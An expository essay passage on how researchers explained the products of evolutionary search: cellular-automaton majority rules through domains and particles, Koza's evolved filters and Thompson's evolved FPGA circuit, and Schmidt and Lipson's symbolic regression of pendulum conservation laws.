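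An ordinary computer would count the 1s, but a cell has no memory beyond its current state and no access to most of the ring. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das (1998) measured a success rate of zero for the obvious rule, in which each cell copies the majority of the seven cells in its neighborhood. Small patches turn solid, and then the pattern stops changing. At the edge of a solid block of 1s, the last 1 has four 1s among its seven cells (itself and the three behind it), so it stays 1. The first 0 beyond it stays 0 for the same reason.

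Seven cells can form 128 patterns, so a rule is a list of 128 answers. This is the best rule from the group's experiments, with each character standing for four of the answers:

```
0504058605000F77 037755877BFFB77F
```

Anyone can use the list to look up what a cell does next. Nothing in it refers to a majority.

Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no rule of this kind can be perfect. According to *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014), they began to suspect this because they had trouble evolving better rules. A short argument shows why. Suppose a rule worked on rings of every size. On a ring with a few 1s among many 0s, it must eventually reach all 0s. The last pattern before that, P, contains at least one 1. It must also contain more 0s than 1s, or the rule would have had to settle on 1s.

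We can now build a much longer ring from many copies of P and one solid block of 1s, just long enough to put the 1s ahead by one. In the next step, the copies of P turn into 0s and the block stays all 1s, except perhaps for a dozen cells near the two joins. With enough copies of P, the 0s are now ahead, so the rule has to settle on 0s even though the 1s had the majority at the start.

The argument relies on rings of any length, so it doesn't exclude a perfect rule for exactly 149 cells, though nobody has come close to one. It also assumes a single rule. Fukś (1997) showed in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* that applying two very simple rules one after the other always gives the right answer, but something outside the ring has to keep time and switch the rules.

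### Breeding the rules

Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield used a genetic algorithm on the 128-bit strings. Each run had 100 rules and lasted 100 generations. In each generation, the algorithm tested every rule on 100 new starting states and kept the best 20, whose offspring replaced the rest. The training states ranged evenly from nearly all 0s to nearly all 1s. The final test used 10,000 states in which each cell was equally likely to be 0 or 1. These were harder because the majority typically led by only about ten cells.

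Of 300 runs, 11 produced rules that gave the same answer almost every time. Another 280 produced rules that relied on detecting one long block of identical cells. Such a rule might turn every cell to 1 unless the ring contained a block of about eight 0s, which then grew to fill the ring. Long blocks of 0s are more likely when 0s are common, so this works better than guessing on a ring of 149 cells. On a much larger ring, a block of eight 0s turns up by chance whatever the majority is, so the rule does no better than guessing.

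The other nine runs produced better rules, including the one printed above. That rule was 77.5 percent accurate on 149 cells and still performed well on larger rings.

Andre, Bennett and Koza (1996), in *Discovery by Genetic Programming of a Cellular Automata Rule that is Better*, evolved programs that calculate a cell's next state from its seven inputs, along with the subroutines those programs use. Running such a program on all 128 input patterns gives the rule's table. They reported an accuracy of 82.326 percent, higher than any rule then known, whether written by people or found by machine. The rules it beat included the GKL rule, which Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed in 1978 to study reliable computation, not for majority voting.

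| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for one long block | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Best from the genetic algorithm | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Genetic programming | 82.8% | 76.5% | 72.3% |

These figures come from Crutchfield and colleagues, who tested each rule on 10,000 starting states for each size of ring. The genetic programming rule no longer had an advantage on rings of 999 cells. Crutchfield and colleagues also estimated that the search for that rule had used about 2,500 times as much computation as their own, partly because its population was so large (Andre, Bennett and Koza used 51,200 programs). So the comparison doesn't show that breeding program trees works better than breeding bit strings.

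The genetic programming rule's lead over rules written by people was also small. In *Conceptual Structure in Cellular Automata* (2008), Marques-Pita and Rocha tested ten rules on 100,000 states with a majority of 0s and 100,000 with a majority of 1s. The genetic programming rule averaged 82.3 percent and GKL 81.4 percent, a clear difference with so many tests. A rule that Das designed by hand reached 82.1 percent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Ferreira had reported 82.51 and 82.55 percent for two rules of her own and ranked them above the genetic programming rule, but both scored slightly below it in this test.

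### From cells to particles

A space-time diagram shows how a rule behaves, with one row of cells for each step and time running down the page. Diagrams of the 77.5 percent rule show large regions of solid 0s, solid 1s and checkerboard (0101...), with sharp edges between them.

James Crutchfield and James Hanson had developed a method for analysing such diagrams, called computational mechanics. Its first step is to identify the regular backgrounds, or domains. A domain is a pattern that looks the same all along its length and that the rule turns into the same kind of pattern at every step. The checkerboard is a domain because the rule table's entry for 0101010 is 0 and its entry for 1010101 is 1, so every cell flips and the region is still a checkerboard.

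Next, blank out the domains. A small program reads along each row, recognises which domain a cell belongs to, and marks only the cells that don't fit. In the filtered diagram, the busy picture becomes a few thin lines, which are the paths of the boundaries. Crutchfield and colleagues call these boundaries particles, because each kind keeps a constant speed until it hits another. The rule has six:

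| Particle | On its left | On its right | Cells per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0s | 1s | splits at once into γ and μ |
| β | 1s | 0s | 0 |
| γ | 0s | checkerboard | 1 to the left |
| μ | checkerboard | 1s | 1 to the right |
| δ | checkerboard | 0s | 3 to the left |
| η | 1s | checkerboard | 3 to the right |

Five kinds of collision complete the catalogue:

```
γ + β  →  η
μ + β  →  δ
η + δ  →  β
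η + μ  →  nothing (only 1s remain)
γ + δ  →  nothing (only 0s remain)
```

### One collision, cell by cell

The GKL rule behaves very much like this evolved rule and is simple enough to run by hand. In its mirror image, a 0 becomes 1 if the cells one and three places to its right are both 1. A 1 becomes 0 if the cells one and three places to its left are both 0. Otherwise the cell stays the same. Here the mirror image runs on a ring of 23 cells, with # for 1 and a dot for 0. The right end joins the left, so the ring starts with one block of fifteen 1s and one block of eight 0s.

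```
 0  ###........############
 1  ###.......#.###########
 2  ###......#.#.##########
 3  ###.....#.#.#.#########
 4  ###....#.#.#.#.########
 5  ###...#.#.#.#.#.#######
 6  ###..#.#.#.#.#.#.######
 7  ###.###.#.#.#.#.#.#####
 8  ##########.#.#.#.#.####
 9  #############.#.#.#.###
10  ################.#.#.##
11  ###################.#.#
12  ######################.
13  #######################
```

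The edge after the third cell is β, which stays still. At the other end of the 0s, a checkerboard forms and spreads in both directions at one cell per step. Its left edge, γ, reaches β first because it has to cross only eight 0s, while its right edge, μ, has to cross fifteen 1s to reach β from the other side. γ and β collide in step 7 and produce η, which moves three times as fast as μ. When η catches μ, only 1s are left. If the block of 1s had been shorter than the block of 0s, μ would have reached β first and produced δ, and the ring would have ended as all 0s.

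γ and μ start together and move equally fast, so the order in which they arrive shows which block is longer. The ring can therefore compare the two lengths without any cell measuring a block.

A random start has many blocks, and there the collisions do something subtler. Take a ring of 149 cells that has already settled into four blocks:

```
43 ones, 20 zeros, 28 ones, 58 zeros
```

The 0s outnumber the 1s by 78 to 71. A checkerboard opens between the two short blocks. Its left edge meets a β after 20 steps and becomes η, and its right edge meets the other β after 28 steps and becomes δ. The η and δ move toward each other, each at three cells per step, and meet at step 32, leaving a new β 16 cells to the right of where the two short blocks touched.

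Crutchfield and colleagues show that, in general, for a block of W 0s and a block of B 1s, the new β lies 2(B − W) cells to the right, as long as neither block is more than twice as long as the other. Otherwise the shorter block vanishes. When the new β forms, both blocks are gone, but its position shows which was longer and by how much, and this information affects later collisions.

The record overstates the 1s, however. Of the 48 cells in the two short blocks, 28 were 1s, but with the new boundary 36 of those cells go to the 1s. That leaves 79 ones against 70 zeros, and the 1s win at about step 140, which is the wrong answer.

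Crutchfield and colleagues found that errors of this kind, in which small blocks get cut off from others like them, become more common on larger rings. That is why the accuracy falls from 77.5 to 72.8 percent. The other errors happen earlier, in the first few steps, when the rule sometimes turns the random start into blocks that already have the wrong majority.

### Testing the particle account

A plausible explanation based on moving boundaries could still leave out what makes the rule work. To test theirs, Crutchfield and colleagues worked with Wim Hordijk to build models that contain no cells. Each model starts with a random arrangement of particles, in the proportions that the rule typically produces once its domains have formed. It then moves the particles at their listed speeds, applies the listed collisions, and records the final state. They built models of the 77.5 percent rule, which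 appeared in generation 64 of its run, and of five of its ancestors.

| Generation | Measured accuracy | Particle model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 13 | 51.3% | 52.4% |
| 17 | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| 18 | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| 33 | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| 64 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Where the model's predictions were wrong, they overestimated the rule's performance. The largest error was for the rule from generation 18, which has an extra background that lasts a long time before it disappears and that the catalogue left out. The models also treat particles as points, although real ones are several cells wide. The starting proportions come from running the rule, so the models don't explain how the first steps turn noise into blocks. They show, however, that after those steps the particles' speeds and collisions account for nearly all of the rule's success.

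The researchers also altered the rules themselves to test whether the checkerboard contributed to their accuracy. The generation 8 rule produced checkerboards, but changing the two table entries that sustain them had no effect on its accuracy. The same kind of change cut the accuracy of the generation 17 rule from 59.5 to 54 percent. The checkerboard had begun as a harmless by-product, but by generation 17 it was making the rule more accurate.

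Particles also explained why another evolved rule did worse. This rule runs the same kind of race, with stripes in place of the checkerboard, but its two edges approach β at different speeds. A block of 0s therefore wins even if it is only slightly more than half as long as the block of 1s. When Crutchfield and colleagues started this rule with 85 ones next to 64 zeros, it settled on 0s.

This account does the main thing an explanation should do, which is to let a person predict what the rule will do in a new case. For the ring with four blocks, a few sums replace about 20,000 table look-ups. The particle catalogue is longer than the rule itself, which fits in 32 characters, but it shortens the description of the rule's behaviour, which was the part that was hard to understand.

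It is hard to see how anyone could have found this explanation by simplifying the code. Each entry in the table covers only seven cells, while a block may be 50 cells long and a race may last 100 steps. "Block", "boundary" and "race" describe what happens when many cells apply the table over and over, so even a better simplifier would not find them in its 128 bits. Crutchfield and colleagues compare reading the table to studying the electrons in a pocket calculator to find out how it computes a square root.

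### What the genetic programming rule was doing

Andre and colleagues used the same vocabulary to say that their rule differed from all earlier ones in having a larger and more intricate repertoire of domains and particles. But a large repertoire makes this kind of explanation unwieldy. Marques-Pita and Rocha (2011), in *Schema Redescription in Cellular Automata*, counted at least ten domains in the rule's diagrams. Ten domains allow 90 kinds of boundary, compared with six for three domains, and each pair of boundaries may collide in a different way.

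So they went back to the table and compressed it. Many of its 128 entries differ only in cells that make no difference to the outcome. With a star for such a cell, six patterns cover every case in which the middle cell changes:

```
0 becomes 1          1 becomes 0
* * * 0 1 * 1        0 * 0 1 * * *
* * 1 0 * * 1        0 * * 1 0 * *
1 * * 0 * * 1        0 * * 1 * * 0
```

A 0 becomes 1 if the cell three places to its right is 1 and at least one of its immediate neighbours or the cell three places to its left is also 1. A 1 becomes 0 if the cell three places to its left is 0 and at least one of its immediate neighbours or the cell three places to its right is also 0. The second and sixth of the seven cells never affect the result, as Ferreira also pointed out in *GP Rule Problem*.

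The top line of the two lists is the whole of the mirrored GKL rule, so the evolved rule makes every change that rule makes, plus some others. On solid blocks it opens the same checkerboard, with edges that move at the same speeds, although Andre and colleagues had called their rule qualitatively different and its diagrams do look different. From the ring of 23 cells above, it also ends in all 1s, after 11 steps instead of 13.

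Marques-Pita and Rocha concluded that many of the extra domains are redundant. In one diagram, they found a collision that seemed to leave the same two boundaries it started with, and they showed that some patterns in the rule's behaviour evolve independently of one another. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a few diagrams and the small difference in accuracy between the genetic programming rule and GKL. They credit the extra patterns with the improvement over GKL without identifying the starting states in which those patterns help. The explanation borrowed from GKL therefore covers the rule's main mechanism but not the improvement that set the record.

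They also drew the wider lesson that researchers had paid too much attention to visible behaviour and too little to the local rule. Their own result supports this, since nobody had noticed the resemblance by looking at the diagrams. Without any reference to particles, the compressed table also gives reason to expect that the rule should be equally good at both kinds of majority, because the two lists are mirror images with 0 and 1 exchanged. In their test it scored 82.2 percent when 0s were in the majority and 82.5 percent when 1s were, whereas the rule of Das and colleagues scored 84.4 and 70.2 percent. But a reader who had only the six patterns would not learn that the rule finds the majority, or how, because explaining that still requires the concepts of blocks and boundaries.

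More accurate rules have been harder to compress. Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack bred rules against starting states that also evolved, as Hillis had done with his parasites, and reached 86.3 percent accuracy. Their best rule needs 12 patterns for turning a cell on and nine for turning it off, and the two lists don't mirror each other. Marques-Pita and Rocha report 88.9 percent accuracy for a later rule by Wolz and de Oliveira. Its patterns are also more specific than those of the genetic programming rule, so a reader can ignore fewer cells.

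## Evolved electronic circuits and how some were taken apart

The rule table of a cellular automaton contains everything that determines its behaviour, even if people need other concepts to explain it. A circuit diagram shows only components and connections, while a real circuit's behaviour also depends on temperature, small differences between chips, and neighbouring wires that affect each other without touching. An evolved circuit can come to rely on these effects only if they are present when the search tests it.

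### Growing a circuit from a program

In the mid-1990s Koza, Forrest Bennett, David Andre and Martin Keane began to evolve analogue circuits, in which voltages vary continuously instead of standing for 0 or 1. Most circuits contain loops and can't be written directly as trees, so the group evolved programs that build circuits. Each program starts from a tiny circuit with an input, an output and one or two modifiable wires. Its functions replace these wires with components or add new branches.

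Koza (2004), in *Introduction to Genetic Programming*, printed an example with 31 points. Without its idle parts, and with its arithmetic worked out, it comes down to these 14:

```
(LIST (C 2.605
         (SERIES END (L -0.277 END) (L -0.123 END)))
      (L -0.657 END))
```

LIST gives one set of instructions to each of two wires. C turns the first wire into a capacitor, and the number after it sets the size. Here 2.605 stands for 10 to the power 2.605, or about 403 nanofarads. L makes an inductor (a coil) in the same way, with sizes in microhenries. In *Developmental Genetic Programming*, one inductor has a value of 0.753 microhenries, which is 10 to the power −0.123. SERIES puts a new wire and a copy of the component in line with the original, and its three arguments give further instructions for these three parts, until END stops the work on a part.

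The finished circuit has one capacitor and three inductors. In Koza's longer version, a chain of subtractions sets the capacitor's size. The FLIP function reverses a component's direction, which makes no difference to a capacitor or an inductor. The NOP function does nothing, and one inductor gets a size that the next step replaces.

The idle code hardly matters here, because a reader who wants to know how the circuit works can study the circuit and ignore the program that built it.

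To score a program, the system builds the program's circuit and passes a description of it to SPICE, a standard circuit simulator. SPICE calculates the circuit's output, and the score measures how far that output is from what the user wants.

### A filter from 1917

One of the group's tasks was to evolve a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and suppresses high ones. It had to pass frequencies below 1,000 Hz with an error of at most 30 millivolts and reduce those above 2,000 Hz to at most 1 millivolt. The fitness cases were 101 frequencies between 1 and 100,000 Hz. The fitness measure penalized errors within the limits lightly and larger errors heavily.

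One run produced a ladder with seven rungs. Koza recognised it as a circuit that George Campbell of American Telephone and Telegraph had patented in 1917, and said that it infringed the patent's second claim. In a ladder filter, inductors lie along the line from input to output, and each rung is a capacitor connecting that line to ground. Inductors obstruct fast signals more than slow ones, and capacitors pass fast signals more easily, so the fast part of the signal tends to drain to ground at every rung. More rungs can make the cutoff sharper. In another run, which allowed subroutines, the slides show a one-rung ladder in the first random generation and a two-rung ladder, made by calling the same subroutine twice, by generation 9.

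Nothing in the run explained the seven-rung filter. Koza could explain it immediately because engineers had been working with ladders for about 80 years.

When the score also included the area that the circuit would take up on a board, the designs became much smaller. All three of these filters met the specification:

| Generation | Inductors | Capacitors | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11 | 5 | 1,775.2 |
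| 30 | 10 | 5 | 950.3 |
| 138 | 4 | 4 | 359.4 |

The filter from generation 30 still had an inductor of 0.214 microhenries in line with one of 288,000. It was as good as a plain piece of wire, so circuits can contain idle components too. The last filter is a clean ladder with four rungs. In the following diagram, a capacitor in brackets connects the line to ground, and the sizes are in nanofarads and millihenries:

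```
source  [C 155]  L 253  [C 256]  L 319  [C 256]  L 288  [C 256]  L 96.1  load
```

Textbook circuit theory is enough to check this filter. With a 2-volt source and the 1,000-ohm resistors that Koza placed at both ends, an ideal filter would pass 1 volt. This one passes 985 millivolts at 1,000 Hz and less than 0.9 millivolts at 2,000 Hz, so it meets both limits at the frequencies where they are hardest to meet.

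The theory also applies to frequencies that the run never tested. For a ladder with eight parts like these, the curve of output against frequency can change direction at most seven times. That is too few for it to fluctuate between the 101 test points as Koza's spiral formula did between its dots. Anyone who knows this has good reason to trust the filter at every frequency, provided that the real components behave like the simulated ones.

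Koza counted 21 previously patented inventions that genetic programming had reinvented. He also tried to evolve filters that nobody had patented. Once a circuit met the specification, it scored better the less structure it shared with a template of the known design, a ladder. He listed eight successful circuits, in which the largest piece shared with the template had between 5 and 13 parts, counting components and connection points. The theory of ladders is less useful for explaining circuits that look less like ladders.

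### A circuit that computes a cube

A cubic signal generator produces an output proportional to the cube of its input. Stefano Cipriani and Anthony Takeshian of Conexant Systems received a patent for one in 2000. Koza's group evolved a circuit with the same function, and it appeared in generation 182. In *Evolving Inventions*, Koza, Keane and Streeter (2003) told readers of *Scientific American* that the circuit performed well, although they had no clear account of how it worked.

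An account could be short if the circuit followed a plan that an engineer would recognise. The voltage across a common type of transistor rises with the logarithm of the current through it, so a designer can build a cubic generator from three stages that take the logarithm of the input, triple it and convert the result back to give the cube. Koza could identify the purpose of some parts of another evolved circuit, an amplifier from generation 45. He labelled one part as the stage that raises the voltage and another as a "Darlington" section, an arrangement that Sidney Darlington of Bell Telephone Laboratories had patented in 1953. In his tutorial, he identifies no such stages in the cubic generator.

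The tests also justify less trust here than they did for the filter, because the limit of seven turns applies to ladders of inductors and capacitors, not to circuits built around transistors. Each further simulation, at another input or temperature, would check only one more case.

The group also tried a more cautious approach, keeping a recently patented cubic generator as it was and evolving additional circuits to approximate its error. Adding the outputs together made the result 7.2 times more accurate. A person can say exactly what the additional circuits are for without knowing how they work, and can measure the error that remains.

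### Two tones and a hundred cells

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit directly on a chip, without a simulator. He first reported it in 1996, and *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) gave the details. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of simple logic cells. A computer can change what each cell does, and which neighbours it takes input from, by writing bits into the chip's memory. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to set, and bred strings of that length with a genetic algorithm. This was therefore not genetic programming, and the circuit could not grow beyond the 100 cells.

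The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people told him the task couldn't be done. A cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds, while one wave of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, 200,000 times as long.

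For each test, the computer loaded a design into the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was roughly the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson's earlier experiments, which scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed. When he measured the voltage itself, even tiny improvements raised the score.

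Each generation had 50 designs. The best of the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. Along the way, the output passed through waveforms that he said would look absurd to a digital designer. The cells are meant to work as logic gates, but they are made of transistors, and nothing in the experiment required the transistors to behave like logic.

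### Cells that should have been idle

Thompson then looked for the parts of the circuit that mattered. First he traced every path that could lead to the output and removed everything else, which left about half of the cells and wires. Then he had a computer fix randomly chosen cells at a constant 0 or 1 and keep each change that did not lower the score. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed to maintain its score.

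Some of these 32 cells had already disappeared in the first step. No path connected them to the circuit's output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held their own outputs constant. (Popular accounts sometimes say, wrongly, that he cut their power.) For most of them the effect was small, such as an occasional unwanted pulse or a short delay. Holding one cell constant caused severe trouble even though its own result went nowhere, but two active connections also ran through that cell. Thompson suspected that the cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

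These cells made a difference even though they looked useless, unlike the idle code in the multiplexer programs, which could look useful and have no effect. Rules for simplification are exact only if the description they work on is complete. Tracing paths would have safely shortened a diagram, but it would have damaged this circuit. The cruder method of changing something and rerunning the test revealed the problem because the test included the circuit's physics.

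Even that method was unreliable near the top left corner of the grid, where fixing a single cell lowered the score too little for the computer to detect, but fixing several caused an obvious loss. Thompson had to finish by hand, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time for rare spikes.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. At about 31 degrees Celsius it separated the tones with a margin, giving a steady 5 volts for anything above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 for anything below 1.6 kHz. Thompson heated the chip to 43 degrees with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 by opening the laboratory windows. The two frequency limits shifted, and at each of these temperatures one of the two tones no longer gave a steady output. The circuit worked perfectly within the 10-degree range to which the population had been exposed during the run.

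When the best design was moved to a different corner of the same chip, it lost about 7 percent of its score. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The best design also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

### Taking the circuit apart

In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a detailed analysis of the circuit. They thought some of the right tools were closer to those of neuroscience than to those of electronic engineering, because an evolved circuit may not divide into parts with separate functions. They fed the circuit unusual signals, measured its power consumption, routed internal signals to the outside one at a time, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate chips, and examined its ancestors.

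They first drew the circuit as if its cells were ordinary logic gates, though they knew this was only partly true. In the drawing, part A contained feedback loops that could oscillate, part B contained more loops, and part C held the output. The drawing also showed that whenever the incoming tone was high, a cascade of OR gates broke every loop in A and B, because an OR gate with a 1 at one input gives 1 whatever its other input is. Both parts stopped completely within 20 nanoseconds and stayed still until the tone went low again.

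The output changed only after the tone went low. Thompson and Layzell found that a single pulse was enough to determine the output, which settled one way after a pulse of 500 microseconds, as in the 1 kHz tone, and the other way after one of 50 microseconds. This took less than 200 nanoseconds. But the logic gates had been inactive for almost the whole pulse, so it was unclear how its length could affect anything afterwards.

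They looked hard for hidden activity. During the pulse, power consumption fell to its resting level and the signals from every loop did not change. They built a small detector from two spare cells to catch pulses too short to see from outside, but it found none. They also ruled out heat from the circuit as the cause. Neither the simulation nor the copy made from separate chips could tell the tones apart, so the effect seemed to depend on how this kind of chip was made.

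The best clue came from the circuit's ancestors. Koza's 27-page record of the multiplexer's ancestry had explained little, but Thompson and Layzell needed only two circuits from their own record. One was the first in the run to respond to frequency at all. After a pulse, it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed in details such as where a cell took an input that it didn't use.

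Part A of the final circuit did the same thing. When the tone went low, A began to oscillate in one of two ways, and B and C turned the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell could reproduce this second step in simulation. This step depended on exact delays in the connections from A to the other parts, and the unconnected cells all lay on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip, so the cells had apparently been fine-tuning the delays.

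Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the length of a pulse set the starting state of A. They guessed that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could not confirm it. As with the particles in the cellular automata, they learned much more from studying the circuit's behaviour than from reading its configuration.

They still concluded that the circuit was highly unlikely to run normally for a long time and then change its behaviour without warning. Circuits with feedback can do this, and a test of a few seconds wouldn't reveal it, but each high half of the wave forced this circuit's logic into the same fixed state. This reasoning is useful because it addresses reliability without a full explanation of the circuit, but it is not conclusive. The reset can't have cleared whatever recorded the length of the pulse. However, the circuit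 judged single pulses correctly with as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side, which suggests that little carried over from one pulse to the next. The argument also doesn't cover other chips or higher temperatures.

### What a simulator leaves out

Koza's circuits could not have surprised anyone in this way, because they evolved in SPICE and could use only the effects that SPICE calculates. Anyone with the same simulator can reproduce their behaviour and inspect every voltage inside them. The cubic generator was hard to explain because of how its listed parts interacted, and Thompson's circuit because it relied partly on an unlisted property of the chip.

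But a simulated circuit can rely on properties that real parts lack. The calculation for the four-rung filter treated its coils as perfect conductors. Real coils have resistance, which lowers the output even at the lowest frequencies. If the four coils together had more than about 62 ohms, the filter would miss its 30-millivolt limit. Their combined inductance is nearly 1 henry, and small coils with that much inductance can easily exceed 62 ohms. A designer who thinks of this can add the resistance to the simulation and run the search again. Building and testing the circuit is another safeguard. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), researchers who evolved antennas in simulation built the promising ones for real-world testing, and NASA's Ames Research Center designed one for a satellite that looked like a badly bent paper clip.

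When circuits are tested on real hardware, physical effects that nobody thought of can influence the search. Layzell and Jon Bird later evolved oscillators from real transistors, and Salon reports that the results were often hard to analyze. One circuit that seemed to oscillate was actually a radio picking up signals from nearby computers. A simulated run could have produced it only if someone had included those signals in the simulation.

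Human designers usually prevent such surprises by restricting their designs. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson (1999) argued that conventional methods stay within constrained regions of that space and never consider most possible circuits. A clock, for example, makes every part wait until the others have settled, so a designer can ignore how fast each one is. Thompson gave up these restrictions so that evolution could use the silicon more efficiently, but they also make it possible for an engineer to explain a circuit one part at a time.

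### Evolving on several chips at once

Thompson did not want to bring the restrictions back, so he proposed to change the test. He would take about ten chips of the same type from different batches, hold them at different temperatures with small heat pumps, and vary the supply voltage. Every design would run on all the chips and be scored on its performance under all the conditions, so a design that depended on a peculiarity of one chip would fail on the others. The chips could work in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He pursued the idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), and with Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

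The first circuit had adapted easily to a new corner of the chip, which gave him some reason for optimism. But he didn't promise success, because no set of chips can cover every combination of conditions. The method makes it harder for a design to rely on differences between the chips, but the design may still rely on an unlisted effect that all ten share. That would be harmless as long as the manufacturer kept making the chips the same way, but the circuit would be as hard to explain as before.

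Researchers have tried letting chips for space missions evolve again after their surroundings change, and one programmable chip regained its functions at temperatures of up to 280 degrees. Other researchers score circuits on how well they work when parts break. *Evolutionary Synthesis of Failure-Resilient Analog Circuits* (2022) describes evolved circuits that compute square roots and logarithms and keep working when components fail. Thompson's method of finding the important parts could be misleading for such circuits, because if a circuit can lose any single component and still work, testing the components one at a time will make them all seem unnecessary.

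## Equations for a bacterial cell that fitted the data but had no interpretation

Symbolic regression evolves a formula that fits measurements of something such as a pendulum or a cell, searching for the formula's structure and constants together. The formula is supposed to explain how that thing works, unlike the evolved circuit, which Thompson and Layzell tried to explain. Around 2010 a symbolic regression program called Eureqa produced two equations that fitted measurements from inside a bacterium, but the biologist who had supplied the measurements could not say what the equations meant.

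Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson developed Eureqa at Cornell University. They had first tried their method on pendulums and springs, where physicists already knew the right formulas and what each term meant.

### Looking for something constant

In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) wanted a search that could find conservation laws. Under a conservation law, a quantity stays the same while the things it depends on change, as the total energy of a frictionless pendulum does when it swings.

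Far too many formulas stay constant, or nearly so. Science News' *Software Scientist* reports Lipson's story that an early version of the program returned 42 when used to find what was constant in the pendulum's motion. Similarly, sin²x + cos²x always equals 1, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) stays between 4.5699 and 4.57 as x goes from −1 to 1.

So Schmidt and Lipson scored formulas on something else, namely how well they predict the way one variable changes relative to another. Suppose a point moves around a circle and the candidate formula is x² + y². If its value is to stay the same, a small change dx in x and the accompanying change dy in y have to cancel out:

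```
2x dx + 2y dy = 0,   so   dx/dy = −y/x
```

For any formula f, the same reasoning gives dx/dy = −(∂f/∂y)/(∂f/∂x), where ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes when only x changes.

This prediction is easy to compare with data. On a circle of radius 5, it gives −4/3, or about −1.333, at the point (3, 4). Two measured positions on either side of that point might be (3.129, 3.9) and (2.862, 4.1). Between them x falls by 0.267 while y rises by 0.2, a ratio of −1.335. Other formulas do worse:

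| Formula | dx/dy that it implies at (3, 4) |
|---|---|
| x² + y² | −1.33 |
| x + y | −1 |
| xy | −0.75 |
| 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) | 0 |
| 42 | none (0 divided by 0) |

The nearly constant formula fails badly here. It doesn't contain y, so it implies that x stands still while y changes.

The score is the average of −log(1 + error), where the error is the gap between the measured ratio and the ratio the formula implies. A perfect formula scores zero. The logarithm limits the influence of points where y barely changes and the ratio becomes very large.

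The supplement to the article prints the implied ratio without its minus sign, and Schmidt and Lipson explain that they changed signs or took absolute values to look for different kinds of law. With absolute values, x² + y² and x² − y² get the same score on the circle, although only x² + y² is constant there. In simple mechanical systems, a similar change of sign separates the Hamiltonian, which is kinetic energy plus potential energy, from the Lagrangian, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy. The Lagrangian generally isn't constant, but physicists can derive a system's equations of motion from it.

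### The double pendulum

The hardest test was a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another and the motion can be chaotic. Cameras recorded a real one, and the program received the two angles, θ1 and θ2, and how fast each was changing, ω1 and ω2. It evolved 2,048 formulas at a time, built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine, and took one to two days.

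The result was a list of about ten formulas, the most accurate found at different sizes, and Schmidt and Lipson chose the final one by hand. The choice was fairly clear because accuracy jumped at a size of 32 points. Formulas almost twice as large were only slightly more accurate, and tended to contain the 32-point formula plus small terms that compensated for noise. For a simulated double pendulum, the formula was

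```
ω1² + 0.5 ω2² + ω1 ω2 cos(θ1 − θ2) − 19.6 cos θ1 − 9.8 cos θ2
```

A physicist can recognise this as the total energy of two 1-kilogram weights on light rods 1 metre long. The first three terms are the kinetic energy, and the last two are the potential energy, where 9.8 is the strength of gravity. Anyone who has studied mechanics can derive the same formula without any data.

This knowledge was useful because the search also returned formulas that were only roughly right. When Schmidt and Lipson used only data from fast, chaotic swings, the search converged on conservation of angular momentum, which is nearly true at speeds where gravity has little effect. With only slow swings, it produced approximations that hold for small angles. It found the exact energy law after they combined the two datasets.

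The available operations mattered too. For a single pendulum, the exact law is that ω² − 19.6 cos θ stays constant. Without sine and cosine, the program found this instead:

```
ω² + 9.7108 θ² − 0.7042 θ⁴
```

For swings of up to 57 degrees, the formula gives a potential energy within 1 percent of the true value, but with the pendulum upside down, the result is 30 percent too low. Someone who didn't know the law and had data only from moderate swings might have mistaken this formula for it and tried to explain the fourth power.

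Schmidt and Lipson also had a way to identify what the constants in a formula stand for. They simulated 100 double pendulums with different masses and lengths, refitted the energy formula to each, and searched for formulas that linked its constants to those masses and lengths. The number left over, 19.6, is twice the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. But they could do this only because they knew which properties to vary, and they acknowledged that someone still had to put a formula's meaning into words.

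### How much physics the score contained

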